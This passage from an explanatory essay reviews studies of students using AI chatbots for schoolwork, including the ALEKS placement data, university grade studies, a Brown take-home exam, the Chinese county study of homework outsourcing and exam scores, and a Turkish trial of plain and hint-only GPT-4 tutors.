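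A 27% fall in average time could mean that every student hurried a little or that some students hardly worked on the problems at all. Rismanchian and colleagues believe that answers taking only seconds pulled down the average, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. A small share of such answers could do this, because the study averages the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of influence. If an honest answer takes four minutes and a pasted one takes 20 seconds, pasting answers to one problem in eight would lower the average by 27% on this measure.

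The differences between age groups also fit this explanation. Older students do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots, while many ten-year-olds work with a teacher or parent nearby.

### The same questions under supervision

One way to test whether students have learned from a tool is to see whether they still do better when a supervisor takes it away. If the tool has been doing the work for them, the improvement should disappear. Researchers used this idea before chatbots. Lancaster and Cotarlan cite a 2015 study in which students got similar marks in online and in-person exams when both were supervised to prevent outside help, but higher marks online when the online exams were unsupervised.

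Rismanchian and colleagues applied the test to a version of ALEKS that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. A student who does badly on this placement exam may need an extra course, which takes time and money. Some students sit the exam in a supervised testing centre and others at home. The researchers had about 4.5 million response times from supervised exams and 7.7 million from unsupervised ones.

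In unsupervised tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. In supervised tests this relative time did not change, with a margin of error of only about 3% either way. Students who had learned to solve word problems faster would have been faster in the testing centre too.

The researchers then looked at whether students answered correctly. New students usually take the placement test at home, practise on ALEKS and take the test again. ALEKS bases most questions on a student's earlier answers, which makes it hard to compare results fairly across years. But it chooses about one question in 30 regardless of those answers, and the researchers used only these questions from the second test. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems.

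A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is a smaller change than a 25% fall in the percentage of correct answers. A student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1, since she gets four right for every one she gets wrong. Reducing the odds by a quarter makes them 3 to 1, or 75% correct. FutureEd's article reports a fall from 80% to about 60%, which does not match the paper's estimate. That fall would reduce the percentage by a quarter but the odds by more than 60%, from 4 to 1.5.

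In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. The last row of the table shows what each change would mean for a student who used to get 80% right.

| Change after ChatGPT's release | Unsupervised test | Supervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time on word problems | −11.6% | No change |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |
| Correct answers, starting from 80% | 88% | 75% |

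The supervised results suggest that students had become worse at word problems, which makes this a severe case of score inflation. A college that saw only the unsupervised results would conclude that students had improved.

### What the ALEKS study leaves uncertain

Rismanchian and colleagues could not see whether students used AI, so they inferred it from the pattern of times and answers. Students became faster and more accurate on word problems only when nobody was watching. It is hard to think of another explanation, so the evidence that students used AI to answer test questions is strong.

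It is less certain that using AI for practice made students learn less. The practice and placement-test records come from different students, so the researchers could not check whether those who rushed their homework later did badly. A study of a Chinese county made this check possible by following individual pupils. The US researchers argue that only AI use is likely to explain both the higher unsupervised scores and the lower supervised ones, but the two changes could have separate causes. For example, students might have used chatbots in unsupervised tests while their reading was getting worse, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graph problems. Experiments provide better evidence, including a Turkish trial in which practising with a chatbot lowered students' later exam marks.

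The sample of supervised answers is also small, with 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the odds of a correct answer runs from 2% to 44%, so a student who began at 80% correct could drop to anywhere from 69% to just under 80%.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth, Rismanchian, has interned there. It is unclear which result McGraw Hill would have preferred, because the study gives colleges a reason to be wary of unsupervised scores on one of the company's products, but also a reason to buy homework that is harder for chatbots to do. The researchers offer anonymised data on request, so others can check the results.

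The comparison with graph problems will become less useful as AI improves. Chatbots can now read images, and some AI systems can control a web browser and might draw the graph themselves. If students were already using AI for graph problems by 2025, the study would underestimate AI's effect on word problems.

The results do give some evidence about students' motives. As in the earlier example with a closed-book exam, outsourcing practice before a supervised retest lowers the final score, so a student trying to maximise her score would avoid it unless she misjudged how much she had learned. In an unsupervised retest, she has good reason to use AI, because it raises the score the college will see.

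### Grades at a large university

If many students outsource their coursework, grades should rise in courses that count it heavily. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this at a public university in the American Midwest. The researchers used an AI model to work out from the syllabuses how much of each course's final grade came from work students could do unsupervised, such as essays and problem sets. They then compared grades before and after ChatGPT's release for about 120,000 students in 1,391 courses.

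The pandemic complicates the comparison because it disrupted both exams and grading shortly before ChatGPT arrived. Grades in courses with only unsupervised work, relative to courses with none, rose by 0.01 points on a four-point scale compared with the years before the pandemic, which is effectively zero, and by 0.07 points compared with 2020 to 2022. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues could rule out a rise of more than 0.11 points, less than half the difference between a B− and a B.

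This is much less than one would expect if most students outsourced everything they could. In the invented example near the start, outsourcing raised a student's homework mark by 20 points and lowered his exam mark by 14. If everyone did the same, marks in courses graded only on homework would rise by 34 points out of 100 relative to marks in courses graded only on exams.

One explanation is that few students behaved like the one in the example. Another is that teachers kept grades steady by setting harder work or giving a fixed share of As. Grades also had little room to rise, since the average was already about 3.5 out of 4. Teachers do not seem to have given up unsupervised work. For a typical student, it made up about 60% of the final grade just before ChatGPT's release and between 50% and 63% afterwards.

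Even if average grades stay the same, AI could change which students get the good ones. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues checked this using students' SAT and ACT scores. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT got grades about 0.21 points higher, on average, in the same course. If weaker students could use AI to get top marks, this link should have weakened most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. It weakened across the university, but no more in those courses than in others. The researchers could rule out an extra decline of more than about a sixth.

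This is evidence against the idea that AI has made coursework grades meaningless, but it is weaker evidence about how much students learn. An entrance test shows what a student knew before she arrived, so if everyone in a course learned somewhat less, the same students could still get the highest grades, as in the earlier example of schools that all spent three weeks on test preparation.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues describe two other studies that found that grades rose. At an Israeli university, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd found that grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mainly on take-home work. At a public university in Texas, Igor Chirikov found that grades rose by 0.12 points on the four-point scale in courses made up entirely of writing and coding tasks, compared with courses that had none. Most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from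 the Midwestern ones, so the three studies suggest a small rise in grades at most.

The Midwestern study also has gaps, because its syllabuses came from an archive to which teachers upload them voluntarily. The archive, run by one college within the university, leaves out some of the largest programmes, including computer science, where students may have particular reason to use AI.

### A take-home exam at Brown

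University-wide averages can hide what happens in a single class. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, teaches an advanced course on welfare economics and had always given its exams in person. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown and wounded nine. Some students were still afraid to sit in a classroom in March, so Serrano let his class take the midterm at home. They were not supposed to use books or other help.

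The average score was 96 out of 100, and 40 of the 86 students got full marks. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 85, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). Serrano had also made this exam harder than usual. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT produced a convoluted proof by contradiction when Serrano and his assistants gave it the question, and many students had written the same one. Some students who often studied together had also handed in identical papers, so part of the cheating may have been ordinary copying.

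Serrano told the class that the final would be in person and that only the final would count if its results looked very different from the midterm's. After that, 27 students left, 22 of whom had full marks on the midterm (Gioino, 2026, *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*). More than half of the students with full marks left, compared with 5 of the other 46. According to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*, 18 of the 27 dropped the course and nine did not turn up for the final.

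The remaining 59 students averaged about 48 on the final, and 19 of them failed. No earlier class had averaged below 65. Most students scored more than 30 points lower on the final than on the midterm. One scored about 95 on both exams, and another scored 55 on the midterm and 59 on the final.

TechSpot suggests that these two were probably the only students who did not use AI, but the scores do not show this, because an honest student could easily do worse in a three-hour exam than in one she had much longer to think about. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that the class had about three times the normal number of students and that the syllabus had promised that both exams would be take-home. Serrano now wonders whether that promise attracted some of the students. If so, the average was low partly because of who enrolled. Georgia's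 scholarship students similarly moved towards courses that protected their grades.

Widespread cheating on the midterm is still by far the most likely explanation for the results. The university was still investigating the case in July 2026. Serrano threw out the midterm, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40.

While students expected two take-home exams, using AI was a good way to get a high grade, and those who cared only about their scores had little reason to learn the material. Relying on AI became a bad strategy when the final was changed to an in-person exam. Students had some weeks to catch up, but many of those with the most suspicious scores left the course instead.

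### Making homework count for less

Other economists at Brown told the student newspaper about similar problems. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson sees students hand in perfect homework and then do poorly on tests, and has reduced the share of the grade that comes from homework. Serrano will give homework no weight. Neither change gives students who want to save effort a reason to stop outsourcing compulsory homework. Sylvia Kuo already marks homework on effort instead of correct answers, yet some of her students hand in solutions with terms she never taught. Her students' exam scores have fallen in the past year, although the exams cover roughly the same material.

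MIT had more success. Copying in its physics courses fell by a factor of four over three years. The largest reduction came when the department replaced lectures in one course with small-group work and provided at least one staff member for every 20 students. In a second course, copying halved after the department made the homework site harder to copy from and replaced a simple pass with grades of A, B or C. According to Pearson (2024), which owns the homework site, students had told the researchers that copying "would not affect my grade" under the old system. They had more reason to do the practice they had been skipping once their records showed the difference between an A and a C. Because the department made both changes together, however, nobody knows how much of the drop in copying came from the grades.

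## AI homework in a Chinese county with two entrance exams

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) follows the same 26,811 pupils in a county in central China from homework to exams, which the ALEKS researchers could not do. After pupils began to use AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The exams include two that decide which high school and which college will admit them, so using AI seems to have lowered the scores pupils had most reason to raise.

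### What the two exams decide

Chinese secondary school runs from grade 7 to grade 12. Near the end of grade 9, pupils take the Zhongkao, which sorts them into better and worse high schools and into vocational schools. At the end of grade 12 they take the Gaokao, and colleges admit them on that result alone.

Each province sets and marks its own exams under tight security. Question writers live in a closed facility, without outside contact, until the exam is over. People who have worked for tutoring companies are not allowed to write questions, and the writers check their questions against the teaching materials on sale to avoid any resemblance. Two markers score each written answer without knowing whose it is, and a third decides if their scores differ by too much. This makes it much harder to buy a mark, as families did in Romania, or to see the questions in advance, as some South Korean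 pupils did.

Chinese AI companies also restrict their services during the Gaokao. In June 2025, Alibaba switched off picture recognition in its Qwen chatbot, as Tencent and Moonshot did in theirs (Ding 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). ByteDance did the same with Doubao, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reports that these chatbots stopped answering questions during exam hours. The platforms planned to block question-solving again in 2026. Before that exam, Baidu said it had not yet received instructions to restrict its model, while a representative of iFlytek, another AI company, expected some limit on all the major models (City News Service, *AI platforms to restrict exam assistance features during gaokao*).

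These limits apply only during the exam, so they make cheating on it harder but don't stop a pupil from photographing her homework on any other evening of the year and getting the answers.

### Comparing pupils who started at different times

The county has more than a million people, and income per person is slightly under $6,000 a year. The study covers nine schools, which teach 90% of the county's secondary pupils. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of exam results for each pupil, between September 2022 and June 2025. Pupils did their weekend homework on a digital platform, which recorded their marks and the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

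In June 2025 the bureau also asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, and more than 96% of pupils gave valid answers. Almost none had used it by September 2022, but about 80% had by June 2025. Many started in September 2024 or January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. No researcher gave the pupils a tool or told them how to use one.

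Because pupils started at different times, Strömberg and colleagues used a staggered form of difference-in-differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that pupils who first used AI in March averaged 101 in their February exams and 83 in October. Over the same months, pupils who never used AI went from 100 to 102. The estimated effect of AI on the March group is then

(83 − 101) − (102 − 100) = −20

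The researchers repeated this for every starting month and averaged the results. They compared each group with pupils who had not used AI by the end of the study, rather than with pupils who had started earlier, whose scores might still be falling.

The method gives the right answer only if the users' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way as the non-users' scores. The two groups' scores did change in the same way during the ten months before the users started. Future users scored only about 0.2% higher on exams than non-users, and the two groups had similar family backgrounds.

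### Better homework and worse exams

The table shows the estimated effects. The study sets the average score of pupils who have not started using AI at 100, so a 20% fall is a loss of 20 points.

| | 6–10 months after starting | Average over all months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | +11% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | −13% |

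After six months of AI use, pupils spent about 45 minutes on each assignment, down from an average of 64. Their exam scores declined over the same period and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils needed time to learn how to get good answers out of a chatbot. Gaps in knowledge may also have built up, since a pupil who has not learned one month's algebra will find the next month's harder.

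Teachers write and mark the monthly exams themselves, so they might have changed the exams as their pupils got worse. To check, the researchers used exams in which every pupil in a grade across the county answered the same questions. The fall on these exams was about 23%, slightly more than on the schools' own.

### The fall in entrance exam scores

The study's most quoted figures, falls of 24% in Zhongkao scores and 18% in Gaokao scores, apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. Across all users, scores fell by an average of about 7% in each exam.

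| | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam, all AI users | −7% | −7% |
| Entrance exam, users for two years or more | −24% | −18% |
| Monthly exam in June 2025, all AI users | −14% | −11% |
| Monthly exam in June 2025, users for two years or more | −21% | −14% |

Entrance exam scores probably fell more slowly because the exams cover several years of work. A pupil who began to use AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material without it, whereas the next monthly exam mainly covered recent lessons. Most users in June 2025 had started recently, so the 7% may understate the loss from longer use.

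Some accounts of the study confuse these figures. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) describes the 24% fall as a drop in "overall student performance" on the high school exam. Fortune (2026) says college entrance scores fell by 18% to 24%, although the 24% comes from the high school exam.

An average loss of 7% is still serious. It is nearly half a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about a third of the way up from the bottom if nobody else's score changed. Most of her classmates were also using AI, so their scores changed too, but she competes with pupils from the whole province, and the study covers only one county.

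### Which pupils and subjects lost most

The effects on monthly exams, six to ten months after pupils started using AI, varied a good deal.

| Group or subject | Change in monthly exam score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour of AI use a week | −5% |
| 5 hours or more | −30% |
| Lowest third of pupils before AI | −16% |
| Highest third of pupils before AI | −24% |
| Grades 7–9 | −24% |
| Grades 10–12 | −17% |
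| Girls | −18% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | −27% |
| Science and mathematics | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |

Pupils who used AI more lost more, as one would expect if AI caused the fall. The evidence is weaker because pupils estimated their own hours at the end of the study, and those who had lost interest in school might also have used AI more. Boys reported more hours than girls, which accounts for most of the difference between them.

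The differences between subjects are harder to explain. Pupils reported using AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30 to 40% used it for each of the other subjects. Yet they lost more in politics and geography than in mathematics or English. Since 80% of pupils used AI, at most about half of the users used it for politics. If only those pupils lost marks, they must have lost more than 50% on average, which seems too much. Pupils may not have reported every subject in which they used AI, or those who stop doing their own mathematics homework may get out of the habit of studying and do worse in politics too.

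### How the researchers identified outsourcing

Nobody watched the pupils do their homework, so the researchers inferred outsourcing to AI from how long each assignment took. Pupils who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes. The researchers counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully.

| | All AI users | After more than five months of use |
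|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing (under 50 minutes) | 58% | 81% |
| Full outsourcing (under 45 minutes) | 34% | 50% |

The users who finished in 20 to 50 minutes scored very high on homework and very low on exams. Their homework scores were about what you would expect from a chatbot. In tests the study cites, two Chinese models correctly answered around 90% of school homework and practice questions.

Outsourcing reversed the usual relationship between homework and exams. Pupils who did not use AI did better in exams if their homework was better, but among users with above-average homework scores, those with the best homework did worst. Teachers in the county therefore had reason to worry when a pupil's homework improved. The users with the best homework also spent the least time working, an average of 43 minutes for those with a homework score of 120, compared with 62 minutes for those with 100.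 The Economist published a chart of this reversal, which the Chinese news site Huxiu reproduced in August 2026. In the chart, as homework scores rise above 100, non-users' exam scores rise to 112, while users' scores fall to 64.

### Users who kept up their homework time

After more than five months, about a fifth of users still spent at least 50 minutes on each assignment. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, but scored higher on homework, which suggests that they were using AI for it. They had not been unusually good pupils beforehand.

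In *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*, Miller (2026) concludes that AI does not have to replace the work of learning, and recommends treating homework as practice instead of grading it. The Economist went further and suggested that AI could make learning more productive for people who use it intelligently. Riley objects to this in *The 50 Percent Problem* (2026), an earlier version of his essay. He asked Strömberg how many AI users had spent at least 75 minutes on homework, since a chart seemed to show them doing especially well. Strömberg replied that only 20 had, each in a single month. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four spent at least 65 minutes.

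Riley is right that the study gives no good evidence that AI helped anyone to learn. At best, pupils who used AI did as well as non-users who worked for the same amount of time. But his claim that AI is "fundamentally harmful" does not fit the pupils who used it and lost little.

A different problem with Miller's conclusion is that pupils chose how long to spend on their homework. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to use a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues warn that making the other pupils spend longer might not restore their learning. A pupil who does not know how to learn with AI could spend an hour on an assignment and still learn little.

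Riley's title also needs a correction. He first wrote that about half of all students had fully outsourced their homework, and in September he changed this to half of those who used AI. The study's figure is half of the students who had used AI for more than five months.

### Objections to the study

The study was not an experiment, and it relied on pupils' memories of their AI use. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists this self-reporting as a limitation, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the lack of information about the quality of the exams.

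Wrong starting dates are unlikely to have produced the main result. If pupils had reported starting later than they did, their exam scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, but they did not. Dates that were too early could explain part of the six-month delay before the full effect, but would not change its eventual size. Some pupils may also have hidden their AI use because the survey came from their teachers. Their falling scores would then have counted in the comparison group, making AI look less harmful than it was.

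Homework time separates the two groups cleanly, though. Hardly any of the Chinese non-users seem to have copied from classmates and finished in half an hour, which is surprising because American physics students copied homework long before chatbots existed. The study averages each pupil's times across subjects, which would hide an occasional copied assignment but not a habit of copying.

Some other event might have led pupils both to use AI and to do worse in exams. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children often do much worse at school, and some might start using AI because nobody is at home to help. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, he accepts the researchers' reply that such events cannot explain most of the fall, since only five pupils who were not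 using AI had a drop of more than 20% over six months. But he thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large. It is more than four times the gain in a Nigerian trial of AI tutoring. The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's scores across seven to nine subjects. A pupil who is good at physics may be poor at English, so these averages vary less from pupil to pupil than scores in one subject do, and the same number of lost points is more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations.

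That is still four times the gain from the girls' scholarships in Busia. Strömberg and colleagues note that a Turkish experiment with a chatbot found a 17% loss in mathematics, close to their own 22%. The comparison is weak because percentages depend on how hard a test is. A loss of 10 marks is 12.5% of an average of 80 but 25% of an average of 40.

AI saved pupils only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their study time, yet their scores fell by 20%. They spent about 35 hours a week in class and seven to nine on their main homework. Strömberg and colleagues explain this large fall by arguing that practice teaches more per hour than most other kinds of study and helps pupils follow the next lesson. Pupils who used AI for their weekend homework probably also used it for shorter weekday assignments.

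The 5 to 6% is also probably too low, because a pupil who spends 40 minutes copying answers from a chatbot has spent that time on homework but has hardly studied. If pupils who fully outsourced their main homework learned nothing from it, they lost all seven to nine hours, or 17 to 20% of their study time. That would make a 20% fall in their scores much less surprising.

The entrance exam results are less certain than the monthly ones. Pupils take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not check whether users' and non-users' scores had followed the same trend before users started using AI. They used each user's last monthly exam before starting AI as the baseline, although it was a different kind of test. A separate method comparing pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds gave an average loss of about 5%. Pupils who later used AI had done no better or worse than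 non-users in the Zhongkao of June 2022, before these tools were available.

The estimates for two years of use, 24% and 18%, are also weakened by their reliance on the few pupils who had started by June 2023, who may have been unusual. However, the loss in monthly exams levelled off after six months. If the early users were simply worse affected than other pupils, their monthly scores should also have been much lower than those of more recent users. The levelling off therefore supports the idea that damage to entrance scores builds up slowly.

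The study is a working paper from June 2026, and an index of economics research listed no revised version in early August. Nobody has yet published a similar study of another county, but there is some related evidence from the international PISA tests. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that 15-year-olds who had chatbots write their essays tended to score lower, unless their lessons had taught them to check what the chatbot wrote. A survey of this kind cannot show whether the chatbot use or the low scores came first.

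### Why pupils lowered their own scores

In the invented example near the start, outsourcing raised a student's final mark only if homework counted for more than 41% of it. The county's own averages give a similar threshold. Homework scores rose by 18% and monthly exam scores fell by 20%, so outsourcing would raise a combined mark only if

18w > 20(1 − w)

where *w* is the share that comes from homework. It would have to exceed 53%, but for college admission it is zero. Strömberg and colleagues do not describe any reward for homework marks. The marks may have mattered informally, since teachers and parents use them to judge whether a child is working, and a pupil who hands in poor homework may get into trouble the next day.

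A pupil who wanted the highest possible score and understood the consequences would therefore have done their own homework. These Chinese pupils gave up a large advantage to save two or three hours, while South Korean families pay for seven hours of lessons a week to gain what seems to be a modest one.

The best third of pupils were slightly more likely than the others to use AI, so its users were not mostly weak pupils with little hope of a good school. The best third also started two to three months earlier than the weakest third and lost the most marks. They had more marks to lose, but they also had the best chance of a place worth competing for.

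Two findings could mean that the entrance exams made pupils more careful, but both have other possible explanations. About 78% of pupils who took an entrance exam in June 2025 had used AI, compared with roughly 82% of pupils in other grades. The researchers attribute this small difference to how busy pupils are in an exam year. High school pupils also lost less than younger ones, but teachers told the researchers that high school pupils had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI, so they may have had fewer chances to outsource their work even if they wanted to.

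Saving effort explains more of the results than chasing marks does. It explains both the shorter homework time and the high homework marks, because pupils get these without trying when a chatbot supplies the answers. Goodhart's law usually involves a reward, but here the homework mark lost its value as a measure of learning because pupils wanted to finish sooner.

Pupils may save effort even when, on reflection, they would prefer to study. Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, model a child who gives too much weight to the present and can hand schoolwork over to AI. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, study a similar temptation among junior researchers. In their model, AI can make a person worse off even if she never uses it, because resisting it takes self-control. A pupil who keeps doing her own homework while her classmates finish early may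 be in this position. Neither paper tests its model on the county's pupils.

The other plausible explanation is that students misjudge how much they are learning. Zhang (2026) reports in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* that the researchers suggest AI gives students a "deceptive sense of fluency" by making work feel effortless. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which students took the effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less. In the Turkish trial, students who had used the chatbot did not think they had done worse.

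The county's pupils, however, took closed-book exams every month. Like the weekly quiz suggested earlier, these exams should have discouraged both mistaken and impatient pupils from outsourcing their homework. Yet outsourcing was more common among long-term users than among new ones. The long-term users must have known that their marks had fallen, but they could have been wrong about the reason, because the fall took six months and their homework was going well. They might have blamed harder material or a new teacher.

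If pupils thought that AI had made them more efficient, those who cared about their scores could have used the time they saved to study in other ways. The study did not record how they spent that time. Their scores fell in all nine subjects, which suggests that most did not spend it on anything that worked as well as homework.

The loss shrank over time. Pupils who had been using AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 but only 16% lower in June 2025. The loss shrank about as much among pupils who had started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain it. Pupils or teachers may have learned from experience, as one would expect if mistaken belief was part of the problem. But the chatbots also changed, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Riley doubts that the improvement will last, because companies now market to students AI agents that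 can do whole tasks for them.

Strömberg and colleagues think it less likely that the pupils who kept up their homework time were more motivated, because their exam scores before AI were similar to those of pupils who outsourced. This does not seem a good reason. Before chatbots, a pupil who wanted to learn and one who wanted to save effort might both have spent an hour on the same homework and earned the same marks, because the second had no quicker way to finish.

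The most likely explanation is that many pupils wanted to save effort and could easily overlook that they were learning less. The survey asked when and how much pupils used AI but not why, so we can't tell how many pupils each reason applies to.

### Why parents and teachers reacted slowly

Adults had reasons to want the entrance scores to rise, even if pupils preferred to have their evenings free. Strömberg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the adults did not do more.

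At first, school administrators could see little effect from AI because few pupils used it. In the two school years to June 2024, it lowered the county's average exam score by only about 3.4%. By June 2025, after many more pupils had started using it, the drop was 9.9%.

Teachers usually see a pupil's marks in only one subject. Without AI, a 20% fall in a pupil's average across all subjects almost never happens, but a fall that large in a single subject occurs in about 4% of cases, so a history teacher might think the pupil was having a bad term. That explanation is less convincing for a whole class. In a class of 55, about 44 pupils were using AI by June 2025, and a teacher should have been able to notice that many were getting worse. But they had started at different times, so their marks would not have fallen together.

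Parents could see marks in every subject, but they also saw better homework, which before AI was good evidence that a child was learning. A parent who checked the homework first would have looked for another cause of the poor exam results.

The researchers propose telling pupils how much outsourcing homework to AI harms them in the long run. This would also help show why pupils do it. Those who had misunderstood why their marks were falling should start doing their own homework again, while those who knew and preferred the free time would keep using AI.

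They also suggest giving more weight to closed-book exams, but college admission in the county already depends entirely on one. Finally, they propose that parents and teachers look more at how long pupils work and less at their homework marks. This might help when an adult is in the room. If teachers only checked the times on the homework platform, a pupil could copy the answers in 20 minutes and leave the page open for another 40.

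## AI and other tools built to teach

In the Chinese county, pupils chose their own AI tools and mostly used them unsupervised. Schools, universities and AI companies have tried to improve on this by building chatbots that give hints instead of answers, or by having a teacher in the room while students use one. Students' rewards stay the same because the same exams still decide their grades. Several trials have tested whether these approaches change how students use AI and how much they learn.

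### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) describes the best-known trial, which took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes, from grades 9 to 11, got different kinds of help with mathematics. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered around 15% of the semester's mathematics material.

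An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the sessions. A teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between classes. Finally, they took a closed-book exam in which each question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Practice and exam marks both counted towards their final grades.

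The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, which had different help during practice. The first had only textbooks and notes. The second had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to help with the problem and do as the pupil asked. The third had a version of the same chatbot that gave hints. Its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and required it to ask for the pupil's own work first, reveal as little as possible and never give the full solution.

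The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the classes without one.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. The hint version raised practice scores by 127% and removed nearly all the harm, but its users scored no higher on the exam than pupils with textbooks. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about two marks out of 100.

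The hint version therefore produced the larger gap between practice and exam scores, even though it did less harm. A few hints can add up to most of a solution. The chatbot also told pupils whether an answer was right, so some may have kept guessing until it confirmed one. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the pupils given hints had learned far more than the others.

The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues tested it, but its mistakes were probably not the main reason for the lower exam scores. If the mistakes had misled pupils, those pupils should have done worst on exam questions that matched the practice problems the chatbot got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors, which were much more common than arithmetic errors. Both kinds of error lowered practice marks by about the same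 amount, although pupils who read the solution should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Many pupils therefore seem to have copied the answers without reading the working.

### What the pupils typed and what they believed

The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The table shows how pupils began their conversations about each problem. The paper lists only the three most common types of message in each session, so some cells give an upper limit.

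| First message | Plain chatbot, session 1 | Plain chatbot, session 4 | Hint version, session 1 | Hint version, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the question | 38% | 26% | 31% | 13% |
| Asked for the answer | 29% | 36% | 6% | At most 13% |
| Asked for help | 8% | 9% | At most 6% | 22% |
| Offered an answer | At most 8% | At most 9% | 27% | 24% |

In the fourth session, pupils with the plain chatbot were still mostly asking it to do the work. Those with the hint version increasingly asked for help or tried an answer, and they spent 13% longer with their chatbot. Both groups had the same marks at stake, so the design of a tool can change how pupils use it.

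The trial also helps to narrow down why pupils copy. Impatience is an unlikely reason here because the exam came straight after the practice. Pupils could save themselves some thinking by copying, but they had to stay for the rest of the session anyway. They may also have copied to get a better grade. The plain chatbot added 13.7 marks to practice and took 5.4 off the exam, so it raised a combined mark if

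13.7w > 5.4(1 − w)

where *w* is the share that came from practice. Copying paid if that share was more than 28%. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated gain in practice was about 36 marks. With a gain that large and the same exam loss, copying would pay if practice counted for more than 13%. More accurate chatbots therefore make copying more attractive to a score-maximiser wherever practice counts towards the grade.

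Few pupils can have made this calculation, because they did not know how the chatbot had affected their learning. In surveys after each exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than pupils without one. Those who had used the hint version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. When asked how much exam time they would give up to have AI help, both groups offered two to four minutes more than pupils who had used only textbooks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, even high-achieving students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

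A teacher and a member of the research staff made sure that pupils did not open other websites, so nobody using the hint version could get the answer from ordinary ChatGPT instead. The hint version would not have this advantage at home.

### Undergraduates who gained from a plain chatbot

An ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Students were randomly assigned either to be allowed any AI tool or to work without AI. They then took a short test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

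Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second estimate is less certain. Their later essays were also 0.24 SD better. Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the test's rules. Excluding the students who broke the rules reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified these students. The researchers found no cheating in the second session, which students did not know would include a test.

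Among the students who used AI, 61% used the chatbot as a tutor, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays that day but had no advantage a week later. This comparison is weak evidence because students chose how to use AI, and the 9% is only about seven people.

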